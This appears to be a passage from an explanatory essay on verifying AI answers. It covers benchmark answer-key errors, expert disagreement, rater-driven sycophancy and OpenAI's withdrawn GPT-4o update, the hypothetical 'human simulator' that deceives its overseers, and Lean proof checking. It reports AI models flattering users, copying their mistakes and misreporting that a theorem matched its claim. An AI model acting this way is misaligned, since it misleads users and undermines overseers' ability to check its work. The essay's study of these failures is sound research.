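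OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before looking at the AI's analysis. They found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice.

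A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would therefore score about 70%, but the best model had scored 80.3%. Tests that are too easy to pass probably explain part of the difference, since errors in an answer key can raise scores as well as lower them. In 9.4% of the tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was incomplete tests, which let a model pass with an unfinished repair.

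These benchmarks are used to test OpenAI's models, so the company had a reason to find fault with them. But it had created one and recommended the other, and both audits embarrassed it. Anyone who reads code can also check the examples it published.

Even mathematics benchmarks can contain errors, although a careful enough mathematician can check every step of a solution. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch found faults in two of the hardest problems in January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a grading fault had denied five versions of OpenAI's models credit for a correct answer to one problem. The other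 problem was misstated, and two of the models solved it once Epoch had corrected the wording. Epoch also found a mistake in the wording of one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly solved the problem as printed, but its author had intended a different one.

Epoch then used AI to help review the entire collection. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but waited for people to review them before publishing new scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12. This share is higher than the one the AI flagged, but it may include non-fatal errors.

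Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. This is roughly what the formula predicts when the key's mistakes are independent of the models'. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to part of it, so its models might have learned the key, including its mistakes. But among the hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of those Epoch had held back and only 18% of the rest, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

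The audits also differ in which errors they could find. OpenAI began its audit of SWE-bench Verified with problems that a model had failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept a bad repair. FutureHouse and Epoch reviewed questions whether or not a model's answer matched the key. This takes more work, but it can catch a wrong answer that the key and a model share, unless the reviewers believe it too.

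### When the experts disagree with one another

So far we have assumed that each question has a correct answer that somebody could establish. But sometimes the key records only what most experts in a group thought.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, ask how well another expert would score against such a key. Suppose five radiologists look at an X-ray, three see a problem and two don't, and the key follows the majority. If a sixth radiologist is like these five, she has a 60% chance of agreeing with the key. On a test of 100 such X-rays, her expected score is 60, and her chance of scoring 80 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. If nine in ten radiologists typically agree, her chance of reaching 80 is about 99%.

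Someone who answers by tossing a coin can expect to score 50%. As the experts' answers get closer to an even split, their own expected scores fall towards 50% too. The test then can't distinguish experts from people who know nothing, and a poor AI looks like an expert.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and three others answered the same test. The three matched the majority about 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, which was close to the prediction, and about 95% of the time when the five agreed.

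Gemini 3, a model from Google, then tried to spot medical devices such as pacemakers in the same images. On the 345 X-rays where the five radiologists agreed, it matched the key 72% of the time, against 98% for the three radiologists. On the 50 X-rays where the five split three to two, it matched 62% of the time, against 67% for the three. A hospital that tested the model only on disputed images might conclude that it was nearly as good as a doctor. The results for enlarged hearts were similar. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Gemini 3 was 2 points behind the radiologists overall and 35 points behind on the 162 X-rays where the five agreed. The 35-point gap deserves less weight, since only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

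Elangovan and colleagues recommend that researchers report results separately for each level of agreement, and say how many experts answered each question. This helps expose a weak model but is less useful for recognising a superhuman one, because the majority's answer still counts as correct. An AI that read disputed X-rays better than any radiologist would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with a three-to-two majority. Even when all five radiologists agree, they may share a mistake, like the followers of Goldman's guru.

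AI can also match a key much more often than individual experts do. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field agreed with the key on about 65% of the questions, or 74% after setting aside mistakes they later recognised. OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison somewhat favours the model if OpenAI, as is usual, used the subset of questions on which the reviewing experts had mostly agreed. Even so, a system that answered like a typical expert would be very unlikely to score 96%. Astra may know more than these experts, or it may have seen some of the questions in training. We can't tell which from the score, or whether Astra was actually wrong on the other 4%.

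### Letting the AI challenge the key

AI systems can now write long research reports that draw on many sources. Checking a single claim in one may take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral-level specialists to check such claims in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Most of the hidden claims were real sentences that the researchers had made wrong, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The researchers therefore knew these sentences were wrong without having to be better experts than the specialists. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

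This resembles feeding artificial pulses into a detector, and it is open to the same objection, that the planted errors may differ from those AI systems really make. To reduce the difference, Huang and colleagues based them on mistakes they had found in a pilot study of real reports. Of the 143 planted claims, 120 were false, a much higher share than in an ordinary report, so 60.8% is not the specialists' accuracy on an ordinary report. But it does mean that they missed at least 33 of the 120 errors.

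The researchers concluded that a key from these experts should be open to revision. Their procedure, called *audit-then-score*, works as follows.

1. Experts judge each claim and write down their reasons. Their judgements form the first version of the key.
2. A model checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it must submit its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor compares the model's reasons with those already on record, and changes the key if the model's are stronger.
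4. The researchers score the model against the revised key.

The same specialists audited three AI systems, each stronger than the last. The share of planted claims on which the key was right rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the work by some of its authors, attributes this to the easier task. An expert who starts from scratch has to find the evidence, whereas an auditor can compare two cases that have already been made. The specialists also returned to the same reports several times, so extra time and familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

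The specialists didn't simply defer to the AI. Based on the percentages that Huang and colleagues give for the specialists' decisions on the 143 planted claims, the AI was right and the specialists wrong on 40, and the specialists changed their minds about 32 of these. The specialists were right and the AI wrong on 23, and it misled them on 4. Both were wrong on 16, and the key stayed wrong on all of these because the AI's answers matched the specialists' mistakes.

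The same weakness affects another result from Huang and colleagues. Their checking system, DeepFact-Eval, agreed with the answer key of SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, 84.6% of the time. After examining the disagreements, they estimated its accuracy at 94.7%, which would mean that about two thirds of its apparent errors were correct answers. But because they examined only the disagreements, this estimate still counts any mistake the system shares with the key as a correct answer.

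The procedure takes less work than one might expect. The first round took about two thirds of the experts' time, and the number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 to 182 by the last. A greater worry is that a key may gradually come to reflect the opinions of the AIs it is meant to test. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated revisions could fit the key to the challengers' habits of reasoning. They plan to have AI auditors handle most future revisions, with experts checking the key again whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. They would also keep testing the key against the planted claims, whose answers don't depend on anybody's opinion of the AI.

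### Scores near the key's error rate

Suppose an audit shows that exactly 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, but not which ones. The table gives the accuracy an AI could have at various scores, with no assumption about whether its mistakes are independent.

| Score | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 97% | 87% | 93% |
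| 100% | 90% | 90% |

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, an AI that scores 90% may have answered every question correctly and lost marks only where the key is wrong. Or it may have repeated all the key's mistakes and made as many of its own. The score rules out an AI that is mostly guessing, but it can't show whether the AI is more accurate than the people who wrote the key.

An AI can score above 90% on this test only by repeating wrong entries in the key, so beyond that point its highest possible accuracy falls as its score rises. If a new model raises the score from 90% to 97%, it may be more accurate or better at predicting what the people who wrote the key believed.

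Testers have only a rough idea of the error rate. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by almost 7 percentage points, and the estimates for Humanity's Last Exam differed by more. When two leading models are 2 points apart, these audits can't show which is more accurate. Even a perfect key wouldn't always help. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that two systems that both score 99% may still differ in ability if the test has too few questions that separate strong performers.

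Testers can learn more by investigating the disputed answers. An AI that scores 90% on 1,000 questions disagrees with the key on 100 of them, which take much less work to investigate than all 1,000. If independent checks support the AI's answers on 90 of those, it knows things that the people who wrote the key did not. The testers would still have to check a random sample of the other 900, since any mistakes the AI shares with the key will be among them. Statisticians can also estimate accuracy without a key, but only by making assumptions about which mistakes are independent.

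## What happens when judges reward agreement with their own beliefs?

Most people who use an AI have neither the time nor the means to investigate a disputed answer. They have to decide how far to trust the AI from the answer itself, and often they can compare it only with what they already believe. A small calculation shows that this can be reasonable.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. As far as she knows, the AI she is asking is equally likely to be right on 95% of such questions or on only 60%. It answers no. Either the true answer is no and the AI is right, or the true answer is yes and the AI is wrong. Given what the judge believes, the probability of a no is

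- 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14 if the AI is 95% accurate;
- 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.42 if it is 60% accurate.

If the weaker of two AIs is three times as likely as the better one to contradict a judge, a contradiction lowers the probability that she has the better one from 50% to 25%.

She should also become less sure of her own answer. Averaged over the two possibilities, the AI is right 77.5% of the time, so the probability that the answer is yes becomes

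0.9 × 0.225 / (0.9 × 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.775) ≈ 72%.

Making only one of these changes would be unreasonable. If she stayed 90% sure, she would be treating the AI's answer as worthless, though even the weaker AI is right more often than not. She would also be ignoring a good reason to think the AI had just made a mistake if she trusted it as much as before. If she really is right nine times in ten when she feels 90% sure, both new figures are accurate, and over many such disagreements she will be right 72% of the time.

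Rewarding agreement becomes a problem when a judge's confidence is misplaced. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of each of her answers to three unrelated questions, the AI contradicts her on all three, and she is wrong every time.

| Disagreements so far | Probability that the AI is the better kind | Her confidence in each disputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 72% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 4% | 84% |

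Each new disagreement lowers her opinion of the AI, so she regains some confidence in all her earlier answers. If she had known the correct answers, the same three replies would have raised the probability that she had the better AI from 50% to 80%.

Asking more questions helps only if the judge isn't too overconfident. Suppose she feels 90% sure of her answer to every question. If she is right on more than about 76% of them, she will eventually recognise the better AI. If she is right less often, more questions will tend to make her surer that the better AI is the worse one.

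### Judging a source by what it says

This example simplifies a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows every level of accuracy from 0 to 100% instead of just two. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call this way of learning *belief-based* and contrast it with *outcome-based* learning, in which people compare a source's reports with what turned out to be true, like Goldman's novice waiting for the eclipse.

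People seem to judge sources by their own beliefs. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate the reliability of imaginary speakers from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by each. For a severe cough, for example, one speaker recommended either drinking plenty of fluids, which people would expect, or taking valium, which they wouldn't. Ratings rose by about 0.5 points on average after expected claims and fell by about 1.1 after unexpected ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, the rise was similar, but the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

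In a further experiment, with no mention of reliability, 416 people read one claim by a speaker and then rated how convincing they found a second, such as a claim that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They rated the second claim about 0.6 points higher if the first was expected. Nobody had told them that the unexpected claims were false, and people who rated those claims beforehand had found them doubtful but not impossible.

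In Olsson's model, a judge may even decide that a source is wrong more often than right and treat its claims as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues also found signs of this in their participants, who believed a claim less after hearing it from somebody they considered unreliable.

Belief-based learning has done poorly in simulations. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated people who received ten reports from a source of unknown reliability. Some adjusted their trust in the source according to how well its reports fit their beliefs, and others kept their trust fixed. The two groups were about equally accurate, though those who adjusted their trust did slightly worse when the source was quite reliable. They did somewhat better if they started with some knowledge of how often such claims are true.

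Von Sydow and colleagues then let 50 simulated people talk to one another. Those who adjusted their trust moved towards the truth faster at first. But when sources were right 66% of the time, people with fixed trust overtook them, because in some runs the people who adjusted their trust split into two lasting camps. Each camp had learned to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. This happened even though nobody in the simulation was stubborn or had anything to gain from being wrong. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that people can also drift apart simply because they start with different opinions about which sources are reliable, even if their views on the question itself don't affect how they treat the evidence.

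Outcomes are a better guide, but von Sydow and colleagues point out that outcome-based learning assumes people can be certain of the outcome. This might start the regress again. We can judge a pregnancy test by whether a baby arrives, but strictly speaking we see the baby and infer the pregnancy. They still think the distinction is useful in practice, since an untried test is obviously different from a birth.

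### Can disagreement count against a superior?

Philosophers disagree about whether judges should mark an AI down for disagreeing with them. Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that we should give the conclusions of an *epistemic peer*, someone we consider as good a judge as ourselves, the same weight as our own. Otherwise we could come to think ourselves better judges than a peer merely because we disagree with her, which he considers absurd.

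Suppose two equally good doctors read the same X-rays and disagree about 20 of them. The first doctor assumes each time that she is a little more likely to be right, say 60%. She will credit herself with about 12 correct readings and her colleague with 8, and conclude that she is the better doctor, though neither has found out which readings were correct. Her colleague could reach the opposite conclusion in the same way.

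The judge in our example is open to this charge, because she took her own 90% accuracy for granted and questioned only the AI's. Suppose she thinks that she and the AI are each equally likely to be 95% or 60% accurate, and has no other reason to favour her answer. If they disagree, the probability of being 95% accurate falls from 50% to 36% for each of them, and their two answers are equally likely to be correct.

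Elga extends his view to advisers who are better or worse judges than we are. If our judge had been certain that the AI was 95% accurate and that she was 90% accurate, she should have concluded after they disagreed that the AI had about a 68% chance of being right.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, divides the positions in this debate into *conciliatory* ones, which often require people to change their minds when others disagree, and *steadfast* ones, which more often let them keep their confidence. He is known for a principle called Independence, under which I shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led to my belief when I assess somebody else's to decide whether to change mine. *From Independence to Conciliationism*, which criticises how philosophers have used the principle, explains that it is meant to stop people from reasoning that a claim is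 true, so anybody who denies it must be wrong, so her disagreement doesn't matter. Judges who reward agreement with their own beliefs risk the same circular reasoning.

Independence is hard to state precisely. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to it and proposes a revised version. One difficulty is that some answers are bad enough to discredit their source. If an AI splits a £90 bill between three people and tells each to pay £450, we should conclude that something has gone wrong with the AI. A defender of Independence can reply that we can conclude this without relying on our own division, because no share can be larger than the whole bill.

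The case of the three students who corrected the SAT is a problem for the view that people should always defer to someone who knows more. Before the dispute, a sensible person would have expected the College Board to know more mathematics than a 17-year-old. Steadfast philosophers can correctly say that the students had better evidence about this question. But the students could also show others their proof, and the Board could check it without deciding who was the better mathematician.

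Where nobody can offer such a proof, the judge can fairly count the disagreement against the AI if her 90% comes from her track record, meaning she has been right on 90% of similar questions whose answers later became known. If the 90% is just how sure she feels, using it against the AI assumes that she is right, which is the point in dispute.

### Yes-men and newspapers

Judges who reward agreement give the people they judge a reason to agree with them. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen in a firm even when everyone behaves sensibly. The firm wants its workers to find things out, but can often check their reports only against a supervisor's opinion. So it bases part of their pay on how well their reports match that opinion. This encourages them to work hard, but also to report what the supervisor thinks.

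Suppose a worker has to find out whether a new shop would make money. His supervisor forms her own view, which is right 80% of the time, and pays him a bonus if his report matches it. If he guesses, he has a 50% chance of the bonus. If he investigates and is right 90% of the time, independently of her, his chance rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, so the bonus rewards effort. But if he can guess her view correctly 85% of the time from remarks she makes over lunch, he does better by skipping the investigation and repeating her view.

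Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up such incentives and accept less effort in exchange for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and honesty. In theory, then, yes-men are not inevitable, though a firm would still have to find the right contract.

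*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes a similar mechanism in the news. Readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is will reasonably think better of it when it reports what they expected. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore slants its reports towards its readers' beliefs. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, it may hold back a story that contradicts those beliefs even if it believes the story is true. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

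For the judge at the start of this section, the AI's agreement raises the probability that it is the better kind from 50% to 60%, while disagreement lowers it to 25%. So an AI that a developer has tuned to win her trust will always agree with her. Once she realises this, she learns nothing from its agreement, and her confidence stays at 90%, even if the AI could have corrected some of her mistakes.

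In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the bias is smaller when readers get independent evidence about what really happened. Suppose the AI is the better kind and its own analysis points to no. If the judge never learns the true answer, the AI earns more trust by saying yes. If the judge always learns it, the AI earns more trust on average by saying no. With these numbers, and a judge who takes the AI's answers at face value, answering honestly is the better policy only if the judge learns the truth at least two thirds of the time.

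### How ratings train an AI

Training can shape an AI's answers much as the need to protect a salary or reputation can shape a person's. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, and then on examples of good responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model next writes responses to a prompt, the developers' system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. These scores combine several *reward signals*, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

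People can't score millions of responses, so developers usually ask them to choose between two responses at a time and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. If 70% of raters prefer a clear explanation of why circle A turns three times to a clear explanation of why it turns four times, the reward model will learn to give the answer of three turns the higher score. It can't distinguish an answer that raters chose because it was correct from one they chose because they believed it.

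The AI can also learn to tailor its answers to individual users. Suppose half the users believe the correct answer, half believe a wrong one, and each approves of answers that match their belief. An AI that always answers correctly pleases half of them, but an AI that can tell from the prompt what a user believes can please them all by giving each user the answer they already believe.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center described a harder version of this problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the screen would see nothing wrong, even though the AI's internal workings might contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem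 is how to train the AI to report that information.

Two very different systems would do equally well if we rewarded correct answers in cases where people know what happened to the diamond. A *direct translator* reports what the AI's own information implies, while a *human simulator* works out what a person watching the screen would believe and says that. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so training on these cases can't favor one over the other. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when we would most want the truth.

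Better cameras would help people detect some thefts, but a human simulator could learn to predict what better-informed people would believe. So we can't tell from a high match rate which of the two systems we have, even if the answer key is entirely correct. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show that real models work like human simulators.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Researchers had measured sycophancy in real models for several years before it became a public embarrassment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early work. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants adapted their answers to users' opinions and copied users' mistakes. They also found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred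 a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training on human approval could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to raters with limited time, without making its answers more accurate.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Its responses flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

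OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and tried the new version with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reaction. It later called this "the wrong call". The users' approval was weak evidence because part of the training had aimed to win such approval. The testers' unease was harder to quantify but more independent of that training.

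OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the written standard for its models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was worrying to see OpenAI release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones OpenAI wanted. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let such problems block a release even when user tests looked good. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change its training methods and its models' standing instructions.

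### Measuring sycophancy

One simple test is to ask a model "are you sure?" and see whether it changes its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked this.

A reversal can be an improvement if the first answer was wrong. But suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and reverses half its answers at random when challenged. It loses 40 correct answers and gains 10, so it ends with 50, no better than guessing. SycEval, a more recent test, therefore counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. This requires an answer key, so errors in the key also affect the measurement of sycophancy.

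Other tests cover questions of opinion or conduct. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes one called ELEPHANT, which uses, among other things, posts from people asking whether they behaved badly towards somebody. The test checks whether a model validates their feelings, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts their version of events without question. SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model gives in when a user presses a point over several turns.

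*SWAY* (2026) varies how users express a belief and how firmly they commit to it. The table gives its scores for posts of the same kind at medium commitment. A higher score means more sycophancy.

| Model | Belief put as a statement | Belief put as a question |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Gemma | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus | 0.21 | 0.13 |
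| Claude Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.04 |

All six models were less sycophantic when the user asked a question. The models differed widely, but their ranking would be less reassuring to users who give firm instructions. When users phrased their belief as an instruction, Claude Opus's sycophancy score rose from 0.14 at the lowest level of commitment to 0.51 at the highest, close to Llama's 0.53.

These measurements also have problems. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that SycEval changes the timing and strength of a user's objection together, so it is hard to tell which one changed the model's answer. It also mentions a concern that researchers usually have another AI judge whether a response is sycophantic without checking its judgments against people's.

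Researchers also disagree about what causes this behaviour. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* credits Sharma and colleagues with tracing it to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. The title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) contradicts that explanation, and the paper tests models at successive stages of training, including base models that have learned only from text. A model might well learn some of the behaviour from text, since people often agree with each other in writing. But later training can make it worse. An experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, published in Nature in April 2026 and cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

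### Remedies

One approach is to repair the model directly. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) identifies a few units that contribute to sycophancy in two versions of Gemma 2, a fairly small Google model, and corrects only those. It reports an overall improvement from very little training data. The tests include cases where a neutral response is right, which matters because a model could avoid sycophancy simply by contradicting everybody. It is unclear whether the method works as well on the much larger models that most people use.

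Users can also leave their opinions out of their prompts. Prendergast's worker can't flatter a supervisor whose views he doesn't know, and the SWAY scores suggest that even rephrasing a belief as a question helps. Developers could similarly hide a rater's opinion from the model during training. But hiding opinions works only for beliefs that differ from person to person. If nearly every rater thinks circle A turns three times, the model can learn to give that answer even if no prompt mentions it. To remove that error, developers would need a reward that depends on how many times the circle actually turns.

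## Must the checker be more intelligent than the one being checked?

A short computer program that rolls one circle around another and counts the turns could supply such a reward. The person running the program doesn't need to be better at geometry than the AI or know the answer beforehand. This is a problem for premise 4, which holds that when an AI and its judge disagree, only a more intelligent being could say who is right.

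### Finding an answer and checking one

Finding the factors of 8,051, the earlier example of verification asymmetry, takes 23 divisions if we try each prime in turn, while checking them takes one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to find the primes from their product within a human lifetime. If an AI found them, a child with suitable software could confirm the answer.

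A task that is easy to check can still be hard to learn. The blogger Keles points out that we can multiply two wrong factors to see that they are wrong, but the result gives no useful hint about how to find the right ones. With two chess players or two computer programs, we can compare them to see which did better. Keles therefore expects AI to improve at games and programming more readily than at factoring.

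Computer scientists call a large class of problems with this feature *NP*. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose a haulier has 100 crates of different weights and wants to know whether some of them together weigh exactly ten tonnes. There are about 10³⁰ possible selections, but if an AI answers yes and lists the crates, the haulier only has to add up their weights.

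If the AI answers no, the haulier might have to trust it or repeat much of the search, because nobody knows of short evidence that would always prove that no selection works. A judge can therefore find one answer to a question much easier to check than the opposite answer.

Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that would limit how fast any method can solve certain NP problems. Even if the disproof is right, finding an answer could still take far longer than checking one.

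### What a proof assistant checks

Many people can follow a mathematical proof that they could never have found. But a reader can miss a gap, and a proof may run to hundreds of pages. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks the proof for the reader. The best known is Lean, which works roughly as follows.

1. A person or an AI writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, along with any definitions it needs.
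2. The person or AI writes a proof, often with the help of programs that search for suitable steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. A small part of Lean, called the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from a fixed list of rules.

The kernel can be simple because it only checks the steps of a proof and doesn't have to find or explain them. Only writing the proof takes ingenuity, and if the proof contains an invalid step, the kernel rejects it. The kernel's simplicity also keeps the regress of checking the checker short. People can read its code, and programmers have written independent checkers, so a mistake in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with another.

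The two obvious ways to cheat are to mark a difficult step "sorry", which makes Lean accept it for now without proof, and to add the desired conclusion as an extra assumption. Lean reports both, so a reader can rule them out without following the proof.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what its writer meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove that 8,051 is not prime, and asks Lean to confirm that it is the product of two whole numbers. Lean will accept 1 and 8,051. The proof is valid, but the writer forgot to require both numbers to be greater than 1, so the same statement would also be true of a prime.

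Experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed them. They then had AI models look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In 7 other cases, the models found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers had overlooked the mistakes but could confirm them once the models pointed them out. Another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections for such mistakes by October 2026.

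Checking the statement is still usually much less work than checking the proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a project on Brownian motion, a kind of random movement, whose main theorem depends on 227 items. A software tool selects 14 of them for people to review. But those people must understand the mathematics in the statement. Lean could confirm that an AI had proved a theorem even if nobody understood what the theorem meant.

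### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and an unreleased AI model produced most of the material. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved the problem in 63% of the families and special cases in another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. These would show how often the model succeeds, but not whether a given proof is correct.

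About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, which outsiders can check again. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of the projects and compared their proofs with those in Lean's standard library. The AI's proofs are clumsy. Intermediate claims lengthened 40% of them, compared with 13% of those in the library. This is a flaw in style and doesn't make the proofs invalid.

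It is less clear whether the formal theorems match the claims in the manuscripts. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they do. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have since begun checking in *MechAlign*, using an AI reviewer to examine 201 results from 173 projects. They describe one mismatch in detail. A manuscript claims that a certain two-dimensional shape exists, but the Lean theorem doesn't require the shape to have two dimensions, so the theorem could be true even if the manuscript's claim is false.

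OpenAI mentions this omission in its notes. Even so, when Shen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the whole project, it reported that the theorem and the claim matched. Their software then reduced the project's 4,550 items to the 24 that determine what the theorem means, few enough for a specialist to read. Their review is preliminary. It mostly compares the theorems with descriptions in OpenAI's files, and people still have to confirm the mismatches it found.

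A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a written proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof of the claim, but it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the one in the written proof.

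Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, announced in September 2026. At one point the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, which makes it a weaker claim with a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but mathematicians who study the paper can't rely on Lean to check its details.

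Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. Two mathematicians can still agree on what a particular theorem says, since the proof only rules out a program that handles all possible texts.

More than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so people have to check every step of the argument as well as its conclusion. OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it. It also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while other reports credit outside experts. Whoever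 caught the error did not need to be a better mathematician than the model to see that the sign was wrong.

But they did need to be able to read the paper, which was sometimes difficult. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked an older OpenAI model about one of the best-known results, which the model called a serious hallucination. A Lean proof would make this weaker judge's opinion irrelevant, but without one a reader may have little else to go on.

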